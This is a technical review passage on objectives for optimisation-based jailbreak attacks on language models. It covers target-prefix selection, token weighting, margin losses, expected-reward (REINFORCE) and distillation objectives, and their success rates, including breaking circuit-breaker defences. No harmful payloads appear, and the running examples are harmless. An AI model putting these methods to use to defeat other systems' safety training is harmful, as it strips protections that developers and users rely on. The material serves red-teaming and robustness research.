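An attacker using the prefix loss must choose which words to put in the target and how much weight to give each token. Many attacks follow Zou and colleagues in using the same kind of affirmative opening for every model and weighting every token equally. Researchers who changed one or both of these choices have reported success rates several times as high with the same search method.

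### Two faults in a target

Zhu and colleagues describe two faults a target can have. With a *misspecified* target, the model can write the target words without giving the intended response, as when it announces a limerick and then gives cooking advice. An *overconstrained* target contains wording that the model rarely uses, so much of the search goes toward producing words the attacker doesn't need.

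*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) gives a harmless example of a misspecified target. Its suffixes make a model answer from a supplied passage even when the passage contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. The main target is the planted fact, followed by a full stop and the token that ends the model's turn. An alternative target of the same length puts "because" after the fact. When attacks with this alternative failed, the model wrote the planted fact and then argued against it. Items with a lower loss failed more often. The main target avoids this problem because it ends the model's turn before the model can retract the fact.

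That remedy only suits short answers, since an attacker who wants a limerick, for example, can't end the turn after the words that announce it. With free-form questions, the same paper found that a written instruction to follow the passage raised probabilities most at about the 15th token of the answer, and that the planted fact typically first appeared at about the 22nd. A target that covers only the first few words ends before either point.

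Overconstraint can be expressed as a difference between two losses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, compare the loss on the target y* with the loss on y′, the opening that the model actually writes when an attack succeeds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pattern}}(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x) + \log p(y' \mid x)$$

Suppose a suffix already makes the cooking chatbot write limericks, but the chatbot starts half of its answers with "By the Seine" and only 1% with "Here is a limerick". The log-probabilities of the two openings differ by log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. The search would keep changing a suffix that already works, just to replace one harmless opening with another.

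On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that the loss on a standard target stayed well above the normal range even after the attack had begun to succeed. They took the normal range, 0.04 to 0.24, from the first ten tokens of the model's own answers to harmless requests.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by replacing the target's usual first word with one that Llama-3 uses more often and running GCG again. The final losses were lower, though an easier target doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer. The effect on success is less clear, because the main text reports higher success rates while the caption to the results says they stayed the same or rose slightly.

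Reducing one of these two faults often worsens the other. A longer, more specific target leaves fewer ways to continue badly, but the model is less likely to write it. A single agreeable word is easy to obtain but is a poor predictor of what will follow.

### How AdvPrefix selects a target

AdvPrefix, a method by Zhu and colleagues, tries to balance the two faults separately for each model and request. It collects possible openings from models that no longer refuse, then scores each one on two criteria.

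One criterion for choosing a target opening is its success rate after prefilling. The model continues from the opening several times, and a judge counts how many answers succeed. A high rate suggests that the opening is well specified. The second criterion is the opening's loss before the search begins. A low loss suggests that the search can reach the opening.

If r(y) is the success rate after prefilling opening y, and x₀ is the input before optimisation, the combined score is

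$$w \log r(y) + \log p(y \mid x_0)$$

where w sets the importance of the first criterion. With w = 1, the score is the logarithm of a product that appeared earlier: the chance of the opening times the chance of success after it. Choosing the highest score would then favour the opening that already leads to the most successes. But the attacker is about to change the input, so the chance of the opening will rise, and a larger w makes sense.

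Suppose the chatbot would write opening A with a probability of 0.001 and follow it with a limerick 10% of the time. It would write opening B with a probability of 0.0001 and follow it with a limerick 60% of the time. A scores higher when the weight w is 1, but B scores higher when w is above about 1.3. If the search can make either opening almost certain, B is the better choice because a limerick follows it more often. If the search is too weak to reach B, A may still be better. Zhu and colleagues chose one weight on a validation set and used it in all their experiments.

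The first criterion can't be measured in advance, because the continuation depends on the whole input, including adversarial tokens that don't exist yet. Zhu and colleagues therefore estimated r(y) with a simple handwritten input in place of the optimised one. Across four models and 50 requests, these estimates correlated with the success of the finished attacks. The estimates also take a lot of computation. According to Geisler and colleagues, selecting targets for Llama-3-8B took about five minutes per request on two high-end processors.

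### Accepting any of several openings

AdvPrefix can also use several openings at once. If Y is the set of selected openings, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x)$$

This has the same form as the ideal objective, but the sum covers only a few openings. No opening may be the beginning of another, because answers that start with the longer one would be counted twice.

The order of the logarithm and the sum matters. In the earlier example, one suffix gave two openings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, another gave each 0.1, and adding the losses favoured the second suffix. If the two openings are alternatives for the same request, the new loss, which sums the probabilities before taking the logarithm, is 0.10 for the first suffix and 1.61 for the second, so the search picks the first. Adding losses makes sense when one suffix has to work on several requests, but when any one of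 the openings would do, it penalises a suffix for giving a low probability to openings that the attacker doesn't need.

Using several openings made little difference on most models. With a 40-token adversarial suffix, going from one opening to four changed the success rate from 38.6% to 37.5% on Llama-2, from 69.7% to 70.0% on Llama-3 and from 51.0% to 53.3% on Gemma-2. Only Llama-3.1 improved substantially, from 53.5% to 61.0%.

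The gradient of the loss may explain this. It is an average of the gradients for the separate openings, weighted by their current probabilities. If one opening is ten times as likely as the only alternative, it receives 10/11 of the weight, so the search behaves almost as if it had a single target.

### What the AdvPrefix success rates describe

The AdvPrefix paper gives two different headline results for Llama-3. Its abstract reports a rise from 14% to 80%, while its introduction reports one from 16% to 70% and then mentions 80% as a further improvement. The abstract of the version Zhu and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 still gives 14% to 80%.

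Both results are correct. The 16% and 70% come from an experiment in which GCG optimised a 40-token suffix after the request, and the 14% and 80% come from one in which GCG wrote the entire 40-token prompt, without the original request in front. The success rates below are for a single selected opening, averaged over four searches for each of 50 requests.

| Model | Suffix only, standard target | Suffix only, selected target | Whole prompt, standard target | Whole prompt, selected target |
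|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 26.1% | 38.6% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.4% | 69.7% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.5% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 9.5% | 51.0% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

Each headline pair compares targets fairly, because only the target changes within it. The rise from 16% to 80% can't be attributed to better targets alone, because the two figures come from different settings. Llama-3 is also the most favourable case. On Llama-3.1, with the whole prompt optimised, the selected target added only 12 percentage points.

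The failed attacks suggest which fault mattered. Zhu and colleagues take a direct refusal as a sign that the search didn't lower the loss enough, which suggests overconstraint. Incomplete or off-target answers suggest misspecification. On Llama-3 with a suffix, the selected target reduced direct refusals by 25 percentage points and the other failures by 28, so both faults seem to have contributed about equally. On Gemma-2, direct refusals rose by 5 points while off-target answers fell from 73.7% to 33.3%, so the whole gain came from better continuations.

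Lengthening the suffix also helped more with a better target. When Zhu and colleagues increased it from 20 to 40 tokens, the success rate on Llama-3 rose from 54.6% to 69.7% with the selected target, but only from 12.8% to 16.4% with the standard one. On Gemma-2, the longer suffix added 9 percentage points with the selected target and none with the standard one.

The same judge helped select the openings and then scored the attacks, which could have inflated the results. However, the gains were also large when three other judges were used. Across those judges, the success rate of whole-prompt attacks on Llama-3 ranged from 14.5% to 38.0% with the standard target, and from 82.2% to 84.2% with the selected one. The selected openings also raised the success rate of a second search method, which produces more readable prompts, from 5.2% to 77.9% on Llama-3. An attack counts as successful if the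 answer is complete and realistic, whether or not it is dangerous. Zhu and colleagues note that no model gave materially harmful information that wasn't already available on the internet.

### Targets that change during the search

AdvPrefix sets its openings before the search starts. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* that these openings may still be improbable, and that each swap in the input changes which openings are probable. Their method samples new answers from the model in every round, scores them for qualities such as relevance and usefulness, and uses the best one as the next target. A sampled answer is likely to have a relatively high probability because the model has just written it.

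This kind of search can find a good target only if the model already gives a suitable answer sometimes. If the cooking chatbot writes a limerick in one of 50 sampled answers, an attacker who can sample freely has already succeeded. The search then makes that answer more likely, which matters if the user gets only one try or the chatbot decodes greedily.

Xiu and colleagues report success on every request for 40 open-weight models, and an average success rate of 53.2% for the strongest earlier methods on four of them. These results don't show how much the changing targets contributed, because the method also lengthens the suffix, draws more samples and runs longer when a request is difficult. Success also means passing a threshold on the same kind of automatic score that guides the choice of target, so some successes may reflect features that raise the score.

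### Giving tokens different weights

An attacker can keep the words of a target and change how much each one counts toward the loss. The usual reason is that the average loss can be low even when the loss on the first token is high, as Liao and Sun found in Llama-2.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, call this problem *token shift*. They sampled 50 suffixes at regular intervals during a GCG search and measured how often each one worked. Neither the best suffix overall nor the best one from the last step had the lowest loss. The loss therefore ranked the suffixes poorly, but this doesn't show that the first token was the cause, since a misspecified target could produce the same pattern.

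A separate experiment by Liao and Sun shows that choosing suffixes by their loss can discard ones that work. The lowest-loss suffix from each search succeeded on 20% of 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they tried every candidate the searches had produced, at least one worked for 76.7% of the requests, though part of this increase comes from making many thousands of attempts.

Ben-Tov and Sharif, by contrast, found that among their 14 search methods, those that reached a lower loss tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The findings are compatible, because averaging over many runs removes much of the variation between individual suffixes. The loss can therefore be useful for comparing search methods that share a target, even if it is a poor way to choose between two suffixes.

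Most changes to the weighting fit one formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \log p(y^*_i \mid x, y^*_{<i})$$

The ordinary prefix loss gives every target token a weight of 1. A *truncated* loss gives the first few a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Zhou and colleagues use weights that decline gradually along the target, following a cosine curve.

*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) bases the weights on the losses themselves. If L_i is the loss on token i, then

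$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\alpha}}$$

where a smaller α concentrates the weight on the tokens with the highest losses. This rule finds a difficult token wherever it occurs, so it also works when the obstacle is in the middle of the target. The tokens with high weights were mostly about the format of an answer rather than the particular request. The paper suggests that this is why suffixes optimised on very few examples, even a single one, worked on new requests. It also proves a convergence rate for the weighted loss, but a search can converge quickly on a misspecified target.

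Another option, called *clamping*, sets the loss to zero for any token whose probability has passed a threshold. Greedy decoding always picks a token whose probability exceeds one half, so raising it further has no benefit.

A *margin loss* compares the target token with its strongest rival. If u_i(v) is the raw score of token v at position i, the loss at that position is

$$\max\Big(0,\; m + \max_{v \neq y^*_i} u_i(v) - u_i(y^*_i)\Big)$$

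The loss reaches zero once the target token leads every other token by at least m. If that happens at every position and m is positive, greedy decoding produces the whole target. The ordinary loss, by contrast, can always fall a little further.

The earlier four-token example, in which inputs A and B had nearly the same total loss, shows how these rules differ. Suppose that with A, the first target token is unlikely and a refusal word has a probability of 0.6 in that position, while with B, no alternative to any target token has a probability above 0.3.

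| Loss | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary total | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| First token only | 3.91 | 1.00 |
| First token counted twice | 7.93 | 5.01 |
| Weights based on losses, α = 1 | 3.69 | 1.00 |
| Clamping above a probability of one half | 3.91 | 4.01 |
| Margin loss, m = 0 | 3.40 | 0 |

Under greedy decoding, only input B produces the target, and most of the rules now correctly favour it. Clamping still slightly favours A because none of B's tokens has a probability above one half, even though each is the most probable at its position. The margin loss favours B because it uses the same comparison as greedy decoding. With sampling, this advantage disappears, since both inputs produce the whole target equally often.

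A loss can also contain a term that makes unwanted text less likely. Zhou and colleagues add one that lowers the probability of typical refusal phrases, arguing that refusals are more predictable than successful answers. But when *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* added a penalty on the answer that the model would have given without the suffix, the success rate in the harmless document task fell from 99.6% to about 82%. The model can replace one unwanted answer with another, so the penalty may reward changes that don't make the planted fact more likely to appear.

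### Counting two tokens instead of all

*Guiding not Forcing* uses a truncated loss, which leaves out the tail of the target, to look for adversarial inputs that transfer between models. Yang and colleagues argue that the tail contains details that don't matter to the attacker and differ from model to model. For example, the cooking chatbot might put the title of its limerick in bold while another chatbot uses plain text. A loss that covers the title would penalise one of them for its formatting.

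Their method makes two changes. It states the desired opening in the input, so the model can follow an instruction instead of producing the words unprompted, and it counts only the first two tokens of that opening in the loss. They optimised one adversarial input on 20 requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tested it on 200 requests and repeated the process three times.

On Llama-3, which the search used, the attack's success rate was 85.2% when the search counted two target tokens and 71.8% when it counted all of them. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which the search had not used, the rates were 21% and 2.5%. On Qwen2-7B, which has weaker safety training, the rate stayed near 87% regardless of the number of tokens counted.

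The paper's ablation table gives different figures for what appears to be the same comparison. With the opening stated in the input and all tokens counted, the table lists 51.0% on Llama-3 and 4.7% on Llama-2, instead of 71.8% and 2.5%. The paper does not explain the difference, which could be due to chance, since the standard deviations in the table are 25.3 and 8.1 points over only three runs. On Llama-3, truncation appears to add 34 points if compared with the table's 51.0%, but 13 points if compared with 71.8%.

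The ablation also separates the two changes. These are its results for inputs optimised on Llama-3, with transfer averaged over seven other models.

| Opening stated in the input | Tokens counted | Success on Llama-3 | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | All | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| No | First two | 25.8% | 14.1% |
| Yes | All | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| Yes | First two | 85.2% | 50.3% |

Stating the opening in the input accounted for about 26 of the 32 points gained in transfer. Truncation added the rest, but it did not help unless the opening was in the input.

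A plausible explanation for this interaction is that a loss on only two tokens removes a safeguard. Zou and colleagues had restated the request in the target so that the model wouldn't agree and then do something else. If the input spells out the whole opening, however, a model that has written the first two words can copy the rest from the input, so the loss no longer needs to cover them. The position of the adversarial tokens also mattered, since a loss on two tokens was enough when they came before the request but not when they came after it.

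The benefit of truncation also depended on the model. When Yang and colleagues optimised inputs on Llama-2 instead, with the opening stated, the success rate on Llama-2 was 81.7% when all target tokens were counted and 77.8% when only the first two were. The average transfer rate hardly changed, at 49.3% and 49.9% respectively. They suggest that Llama-2 already tends to use the target's wording, whereas Llama-3 tends strongly towards different wording.

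### A controlled comparison of losses and targets

In their *TROPT* study, Ben-Tov and Sharif tested several of these ideas by attacking Gemma-3-12B with a single search method and changing one component at a time. For each variant, they generated 45 suffixes, using three random starts for each of 15 requests. They attached every suffix to 100 new requests and averaged an automatic score of how far the answers complied. This average measures how well the suffixes generalize beyond the requests they were made for.

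Changing the loss did not consistently help. A margin loss with extra weight on the first token had slightly lower median generality than the ordinary prefix loss, and clamping did no better. Adding a term for attention to the suffix also lowered the median slightly, while adding a term that steered the model's activations away from refusal raised it slightly.

Changing the target worked better. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the standard opening with the first words of an answer from a copy of Gemma-3 that no longer refused, which raised median generality to more than 1.5 times its previous level. Training the suffix to match that copy's next-token probabilities gave a similar gain. Both results, from a newer model and a different way of choosing the words, support Zhu and colleagues' view that the standard opening is itself an obstacle.

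Ben-Tov and Sharif's study also shows that other parts of an attack can easily hide the effect of its objective. A handwritten prompt layout from earlier work raised the generality of all the suffixes above 60%, a far larger gain than any change of loss produced. The same layout scored 72% with a row of exclamation marks in place of an optimised suffix, and using optimised suffixes instead added at most about six points. Without the exclamation-mark control, a reader might have credited the optimisation with a success that came mostly from the handwritten text.

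### Why the two studies differ

*Guiding not Forcing* seems to show that counting fewer tokens matters a great deal, while *TROPT* seems to show that changing the loss matters little. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because *TROPT* did not test a truncated loss. It tested clamping and giving the first token more weight, both of which keep other tokens in the loss.

Most of Yang and colleagues' improvement in transfer also came from changing the input rather than the loss. The closest variant in *TROPT* started the search from a readable request for an agreeing opening instead of random tokens. This more than doubled median generality, although the results varied much more between runs. The search could replace the request, whereas Yang and colleagues' method kept its instruction fixed. In both studies, telling the model in words how to begin made more difference than most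 changes to the loss.

The number of requests used to optimise each adversarial input may matter too. Yang and colleagues used 20 at once, while *TROPT*'s main comparison used one. With a single request, the search can fit the easy target tokens and then work on the difficult ones. But when the same few adversarial tokens have to produce 20 different targets, the losses on unimportant words add up and may pull the search in conflicting directions.

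Ben-Tov and Sharif's additional results support this explanation. When they optimised each suffix on ten requests, clamping reached about 1.5 times the baseline's median generality, although it had fallen below the baseline with one request. Targets taken from the copy that no longer refused reached about 2.9 times the baseline, so choosing better words again produced the larger gain. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because they ran only seven searches per variant.

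The studies also measured different outcomes. *TROPT* tested suffixes on new requests to the same model, while the largest relative effect of truncation in *Guiding not Forcing* was on transfer to another model. Differences in formatting preferences between Llama-3 and Llama-2 could reduce transfer without affecting how well suffixes work on new requests to Gemma-3. Even in *Guiding not Forcing*, the results for Qwen2 and for inputs optimised on Llama-2 show that truncation doesn't always help.

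A direct test would vary three things on the same model: whether the input states the opening, how many target tokens the loss counts, and how many requests share a suffix. If the copying explanation is right, truncation should help only when the input states the opening. If conflict between targets is the main cause, the benefit of truncation should grow with the number of requests. Because Yang and colleagues' results varied between runs, such a test would need many more than three repetitions.

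## Objectives that score the whole response

With better target words, the search still aims for a few words that someone chose in advance. Researchers can instead score the model's complete answers and search for inputs that raise the average score. Geisler and colleagues developed an objective of this kind.

### Expected reward and consistency

Let R(y) be a score between 0 and 1 for a complete answer y. Reinforcement learning calls such a score a *reward*, even when, as here, a high score marks an outcome the developer wants to prevent. The attacker maximises the expected reward

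$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y)] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

Suppose a judge gives 1 to any answer from the cooking chatbot that contains a limerick about the Seine, and 0 to every other answer. J is then the probability that an answer contains such a limerick, whatever words the answer starts with. The ideal loss that Zhu and colleagues described is the negative logarithm of J.

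An objective is *consistent* if a better value always means a stronger attack. Geisler and colleagues take this requirement from Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 work on testing defences. If an attack's strength is its average score, the expected reward is consistent by definition.

The prefix loss is not consistent, because it ranks the two suffixes compared earlier in the opposite order to the expected reward. It places the suffix that gets a limerick in 9% of answers above the one that gets a limerick in 18%.

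### From scores to a gradient

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so the search has to work from samples. It also can't measure how a sampled answer changes with the input in the usual way, because a tiny change in the input normally leaves the sampled words exactly as they were. REINFORCE, a method that Williams published in 1992, gets round this by differentiating the probabilities of the answers. If the judge sees only the answer and the original request, the reward doesn't depend on the attacker's tokens, and

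$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p(y \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

The middle step uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p. The last expression is an average over the model's own answers, so a program can estimate it by sampling K answers, scoring them, multiplying the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its reward, and averaging the results. The program computes the log-probabilities by teacher forcing, as it would for a target prefix.

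With few samples, this estimate is noisy. Subtracting a *baseline* b from every reward reduces the noise without changing the average, because the extra term vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_y[b\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)] = b\,\nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Geisler and colleagues start from a *leave-one-out* baseline, which compares each answer with the average reward of the others:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(y_j)\Big]\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

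Suppose the cooking chatbot gives three replies to the same input, and only one contains a limerick.

| Reply | Reward | Average of the other two | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a limerick and writes it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Announces a limerick, then says it can only discuss food | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Apologises | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The search now looks for changes that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. If the first two replies share an announcement, the weights on those words add up to 0.5, so the objective still favours announcing a limerick. Where the replies differ, the limerick has a weight of 1 and the return to food has a weight of −0.5. The prefix loss can't distinguish the two replies because it scores only the announcement.

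The prefix objective is a special case of this method, with one fixed text y* in place of the K sampled replies, a reward of 1, and a baseline of zero. The estimate then becomes ∇log p(y* | x), and following it lowers the ordinary prefix loss. Geisler and colleagues therefore describe the prefix objective as a biased estimator of the expected reward. Its one "sample" stays the same however the model's answers change, and it always receives a reward of 1 without a judge scoring the text that follows.

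### What the search computes in practice

The derivation assumes that some sampled answers succeed, which is unlikely early in a search against a safety-trained model. If the chatbot writes a limerick in 1% of its answers, three samples include one only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, all three rewards are zero, so the leave-one-out weights are too, and the search has no direction to follow. The judge that Geisler and colleagues used made this worse, because its scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1.

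They made two main changes. First, they added a small constant to the baseline, which pushes the search away from the current answers when all of them fail and towards them when all succeed. Second, they mix one random answer with more useful ones: the standard agreeing target, the greedy answer and, once the search has found one, a successful answer. The standard target always receives a reward of at least 0.5, so the new objective keeps part of the old one.

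In an ablation of the mixture on Llama-3-8B, the standard target alone gave a success rate of 35%. Adding a random answer and extending the target to the full scoring length left the rate at 34%. The textbook method would have added only this random answer. Including a successful answer from earlier in the search raised the rate to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

During the search, the method also scores at most 128 tokens of each answer and gives the early tokens more weight, while the final test lets the model write up to 512. On Llama-3, the success rate rose from 66% at 128 tokens to 73% at 512, but on Llama-2 it fell from 63% to 56%. The objective covers much more of an answer than a typical target prefix does, but the text after the scored tokens still changes whether some answers count as successes.

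Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their practical loss is not strictly consistent. With a leave-one-out baseline, the weights are zero whether all three answers succeed or all three fail, so the loss value can't be used to tell which input is better. The constant in the baseline removes this tie, but the weights still depend on the current samples, which makes losses from different rounds hard to compare. They report that the loss still tracked their attacks' progress well.

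### Results on HarmBench

The main test used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests with its own judge model. Geisler and colleagues tested both GCG and *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD treats each input token as a blend of several tokens, adjusts every position at once, and then rounds the blends to real tokens.

| Model | GCG, prefix loss | GCG, expected reward | PGD, prefix loss | PGD, expected reward |
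|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama-2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective helped in all ten comparisons, though PGD gained only five points on Llama-2. These rates come from one greedy answer per request. Since the search also scores the greedy answer, part of the gain may be specific to greedy decoding.

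Most of the benefit seems to come from using the new objective to choose between token swaps, rather than from using its gradient to propose them. On Llama-3, an attack that shortlisted swaps with the ordinary prefix gradient and chose among them with the new objective worked about as well as the full method. Even randomly proposed swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when the new objective was used to choose among them. The derivation of REINFORCE justifies the form of the loss, but a search can benefit from the loss without using its gradient.

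The new objective makes each step considerably slower. In a timing test on one H100 processor, a step of ordinary GCG took 1.3 seconds, while a step with the new objective took 2.6 seconds when the answers were short and harmless and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Most of the extra time went into scoring every candidate swap on a longer text. Comparing the two objectives by number of steps therefore favours the new one. Geisler and colleagues also compared them by running time on 50 requests, giving ordinary GCG ten times its usual number of steps. On Llama-3, the new objective still did better at most running times.

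Xiu and colleagues later compared REINFORCE with GCG on 100 requests, giving both the same number of search steps. REINFORCE had an average success rate of 52.5% over four models, against 25.5% for GCG. But on Llama-3, GCG did better, with 42% against 27%. Their judge and step limit differed from those in the original study. The REINFORCE objective in their appendix takes its weights from scores of whole answers, but computes the loss on only the first 20 tokens of each. If the comparison used this version, it tested something between a prefix objective and a whole-response one. Their own attack, which resamples its target in every round, has the same cut-off.

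### The circuit-breaker result

Geisler and colleagues' most quoted result concerns *circuit breakers*, a defence that trains a model so that the internal representations behind harmful answers break down. In their abstract, they report that the success rate against Llama-3 with this defence rose from 2% to 50%. In the fuller results, they also vary the target that the search starts from, using openings from Zhu and colleagues' AdvPrefix method.

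| Objective | Starting target | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix loss | Standard | 35% | 2% |
| Prefix loss | AdvPrefix | 70% | 14% |
| Expected reward | Standard | 73% | 23% |
| Expected reward | AdvPrefix | 81% | 48% |
| Expected reward | Earlier successful answer | not tested | 50%, on a subset |

The 50% figure covers only requests for which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded, and the search started from those successful answers. The increase from 2% to 50% therefore reflects a new objective, a better starting point and an easier set of requests. With the standard target and all the requests, the new objective reached 23%.

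The AdvPrefix rows are fairer evidence for a high success rate. With that target held fixed, changing only the objective raised the attack success rate against the model defended with circuit breakers from 14% to 48%. On the undefended model, a better target alone (70%) did nearly as well as a better objective alone (73%), but neither was enough by itself against the defended model. The defended model also often produced stuttering text late in its answers, so some of the counted successes may have been of little use to an attacker.

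At least 21 percentage points of the defence's apparent robustness to GCG came from the attack's objective. With the prefix loss, GCG succeeded only 2% of the time, which made the defence look almost unbreakable.

### The judge becomes part of the attack

Unlike a prefix loss, which requires a judge only for the final test, an expected-reward objective uses one throughout the search. The search can therefore raise the judge's score without achieving the attacker's aim. The PGD experiments make this measurable because they used a smaller judge during the search than in the final test. The rates below are from both judges, at an answer length of 128 tokens.

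| Model and objective | Judge used in the search | Judge used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B, prefix loss | 66% | 58% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B, expected reward | 96% | 70% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, prefix loss | 52% | 54% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, expected reward | 93% | 77% |

On the 2B model, the gap between the judges grew from 8 to 26 points when the search optimised the first judge's score. Much of the improvement also appeared under the second judge, but some of it was specific to the judge used in the search. The GCG experiments used the same judge for optimisation and evaluation, so their results were not checked against a second judge.

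The form of the reward matters too. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which uses whole-response rewards to train models that write attacks, has a judge rate each answer from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the request (a), how harmful its content is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The reward is

$$R = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

An answer that agrees to the request and then changes the subject scores close to zero, however detailed it is, because the first rating multiplies the others. The training also scores whether the attacking model's prompt keeps to the original aim, since a model rewarded for successful attacks may drift towards easier requests.

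An attacking model can earn a high average reward without varying its prompts. *Active Attacks* (2025) points out that a model trained only to maximise reward exploits a few kinds of prompt that score well. A developer who wanted to find many different weaknesses would then keep finding the same ones.

### The average answer or the worst one

The expected reward describes a typical answer, but an attacker who can ask repeatedly needs only one success. If each sampled answer succeeds with probability J, at least one of n answers succeeds with probability

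$$1 - (1 - J)^n$$

At J = 0.05, sampling 50 answers gives a 92% chance of at least one success, although a greedy test may still record a failure. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, argue that attacks tested on one greedy answer overestimate robustness for this reason. Ordinary GCG uses less than 0.01% of its computation to generate that answer. Moving some of the computation from optimising the input to sampling answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation. Their tests included REINFORCE with GCG and attacks based on the prefix loss. They also found that many common optimisation strategies barely changed how harmful the model's answers were, and that taking sampling into account could change how models ranked on safety.

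The same objective serves both aims if every answer either succeeds or fails. The formula above then rises with J, so the input with the best average also has the best chance of success over n tries. The two aims conflict only when answers can earn partial scores. Suppose one input always produces a clumsy limerick, which scores 0.4, while another produces an excellent limerick 10% of the time, which scores 0.9, and otherwise a refusal, which scores 0. The first has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.09. But an attacker who draws 20 answers and keeps the best has an 88% chance of getting an excellent limerick from the second input and no chance from the first.

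Beyer and colleagues also propose an objective for attackers who sample, which brings the search back to the first token without choosing a target word. It maximises the *entropy* of the first token's distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v \mid x)\log p(v \mid x)$$

Suppose the cooking chatbot always begins with either "Sorry" (98% of the time) or "Here" (2%), and writes a limerick in 10% of the answers that begin with "Here" and in none of the others. Each sampled answer then has a 0.2% chance of containing a limerick. Maximizing entropy makes the two words equally likely, which raises that chance to 5% if nothing else changes. A single greedily decoded answer might still be a refusal. With a real vocabulary, though, high entropy also makes irrelevant first words more likely, and Beyer and colleagues present the objective only as a proof of concept.

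### Matching another model's distribution

*Distillation* trains or steers one model to imitate another. As an attack objective, it covers more of the response than a fixed target opening does and, unlike a reward, needs no judge during the search. Thompson and Sklar (2024) adopted it in *FLRT* after seeing Llama-2 write the target prefix and then refuse, even when the loss was close to zero. They found that the search often lowered the loss by putting part of the target into the input, where the model could copy it. Llama-2 was especially likely to revert to refusing after such attacks.

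Their method uses a copy of the attacked model that further training has stopped from refusing. The copy writes the start of an answer. For the first F tokens, the loss is the usual one. From there to token K, the attacked model only has to give similar next-token probabilities to the copy's. Leaving out terms that keep the input readable, the objective has the form

$$-\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;+\; \frac{1}{K-F}\sum_{i=F+1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x_0, y_{<i})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

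Here q is the copy, which receives the plain request x₀, and p is the attacked model, which also receives the adversarial tokens. A second version compares the two models' internal activations instead of their probabilities.

Suppose the copy of the cooking chatbot might begin its limerick with "There", "A" or "By", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the attacked chatbot gives the same three probabilities, the divergence at that position is zero and the search can work on other positions. A fixed target beginning with "There" would still have a loss of 0.69 at that position. If the search raised "There" to 0.98 and left 0.01 for each of the others, the fixed target's loss would fall almost to zero, but the divergence would rise to 1.28. Distillation therefore keeps the search from working to force one particular wording. It also provides a signal at every position, whereas a judge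 may return a single zero for a whole answer.

However, the objective compares the models on a single answer that the copy wrote, and teacher forcing supplies that answer's earlier tokens at each step. The attacked model could match the copy closely along that answer and still refuse after a slightly different opening. Matching the copy is also only as useful as the copy's own answers. This objective is therefore no more strictly consistent than the prefix loss, though it covers more of the behaviour the attacker wants.

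Thompson and Sklar report success rates of 96% on Llama-2, 93% on Llama-3, 95% on Phi-3 and 99% on Vicuna, with GPT-4o as the judge. They compare the Llama-2 figure with 56% for GCG, but their attack also used longer inputs and a more flexible search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. In the controlled test in *TROPT*, matching such a copy improved generality about as much as a better target did, which is stronger evidence for the objective itself.

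Thompson and Sklar expected distillation to help attacks generalise because it doesn't require exact words. They optimised one input on ten requests and three models, and it worked on about 90% of new requests to those models. On Llama-3, which they hadn't used in the search, it worked on 3%. Matching distributions evidently didn't stop the attack from depending on the models used in the search.

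### Targets defined by meaning

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as a meaning, and its objective is the total probability of all answers that express it. This equals the expected reward when every answer with that meaning gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. The paper's formal definition also requires each answer with that meaning to have a probability above some threshold, which can't hold in general. With a threshold of 0.001, fewer than 1,000 answers could qualify, but there are far more ways than that to phrase a long answer.

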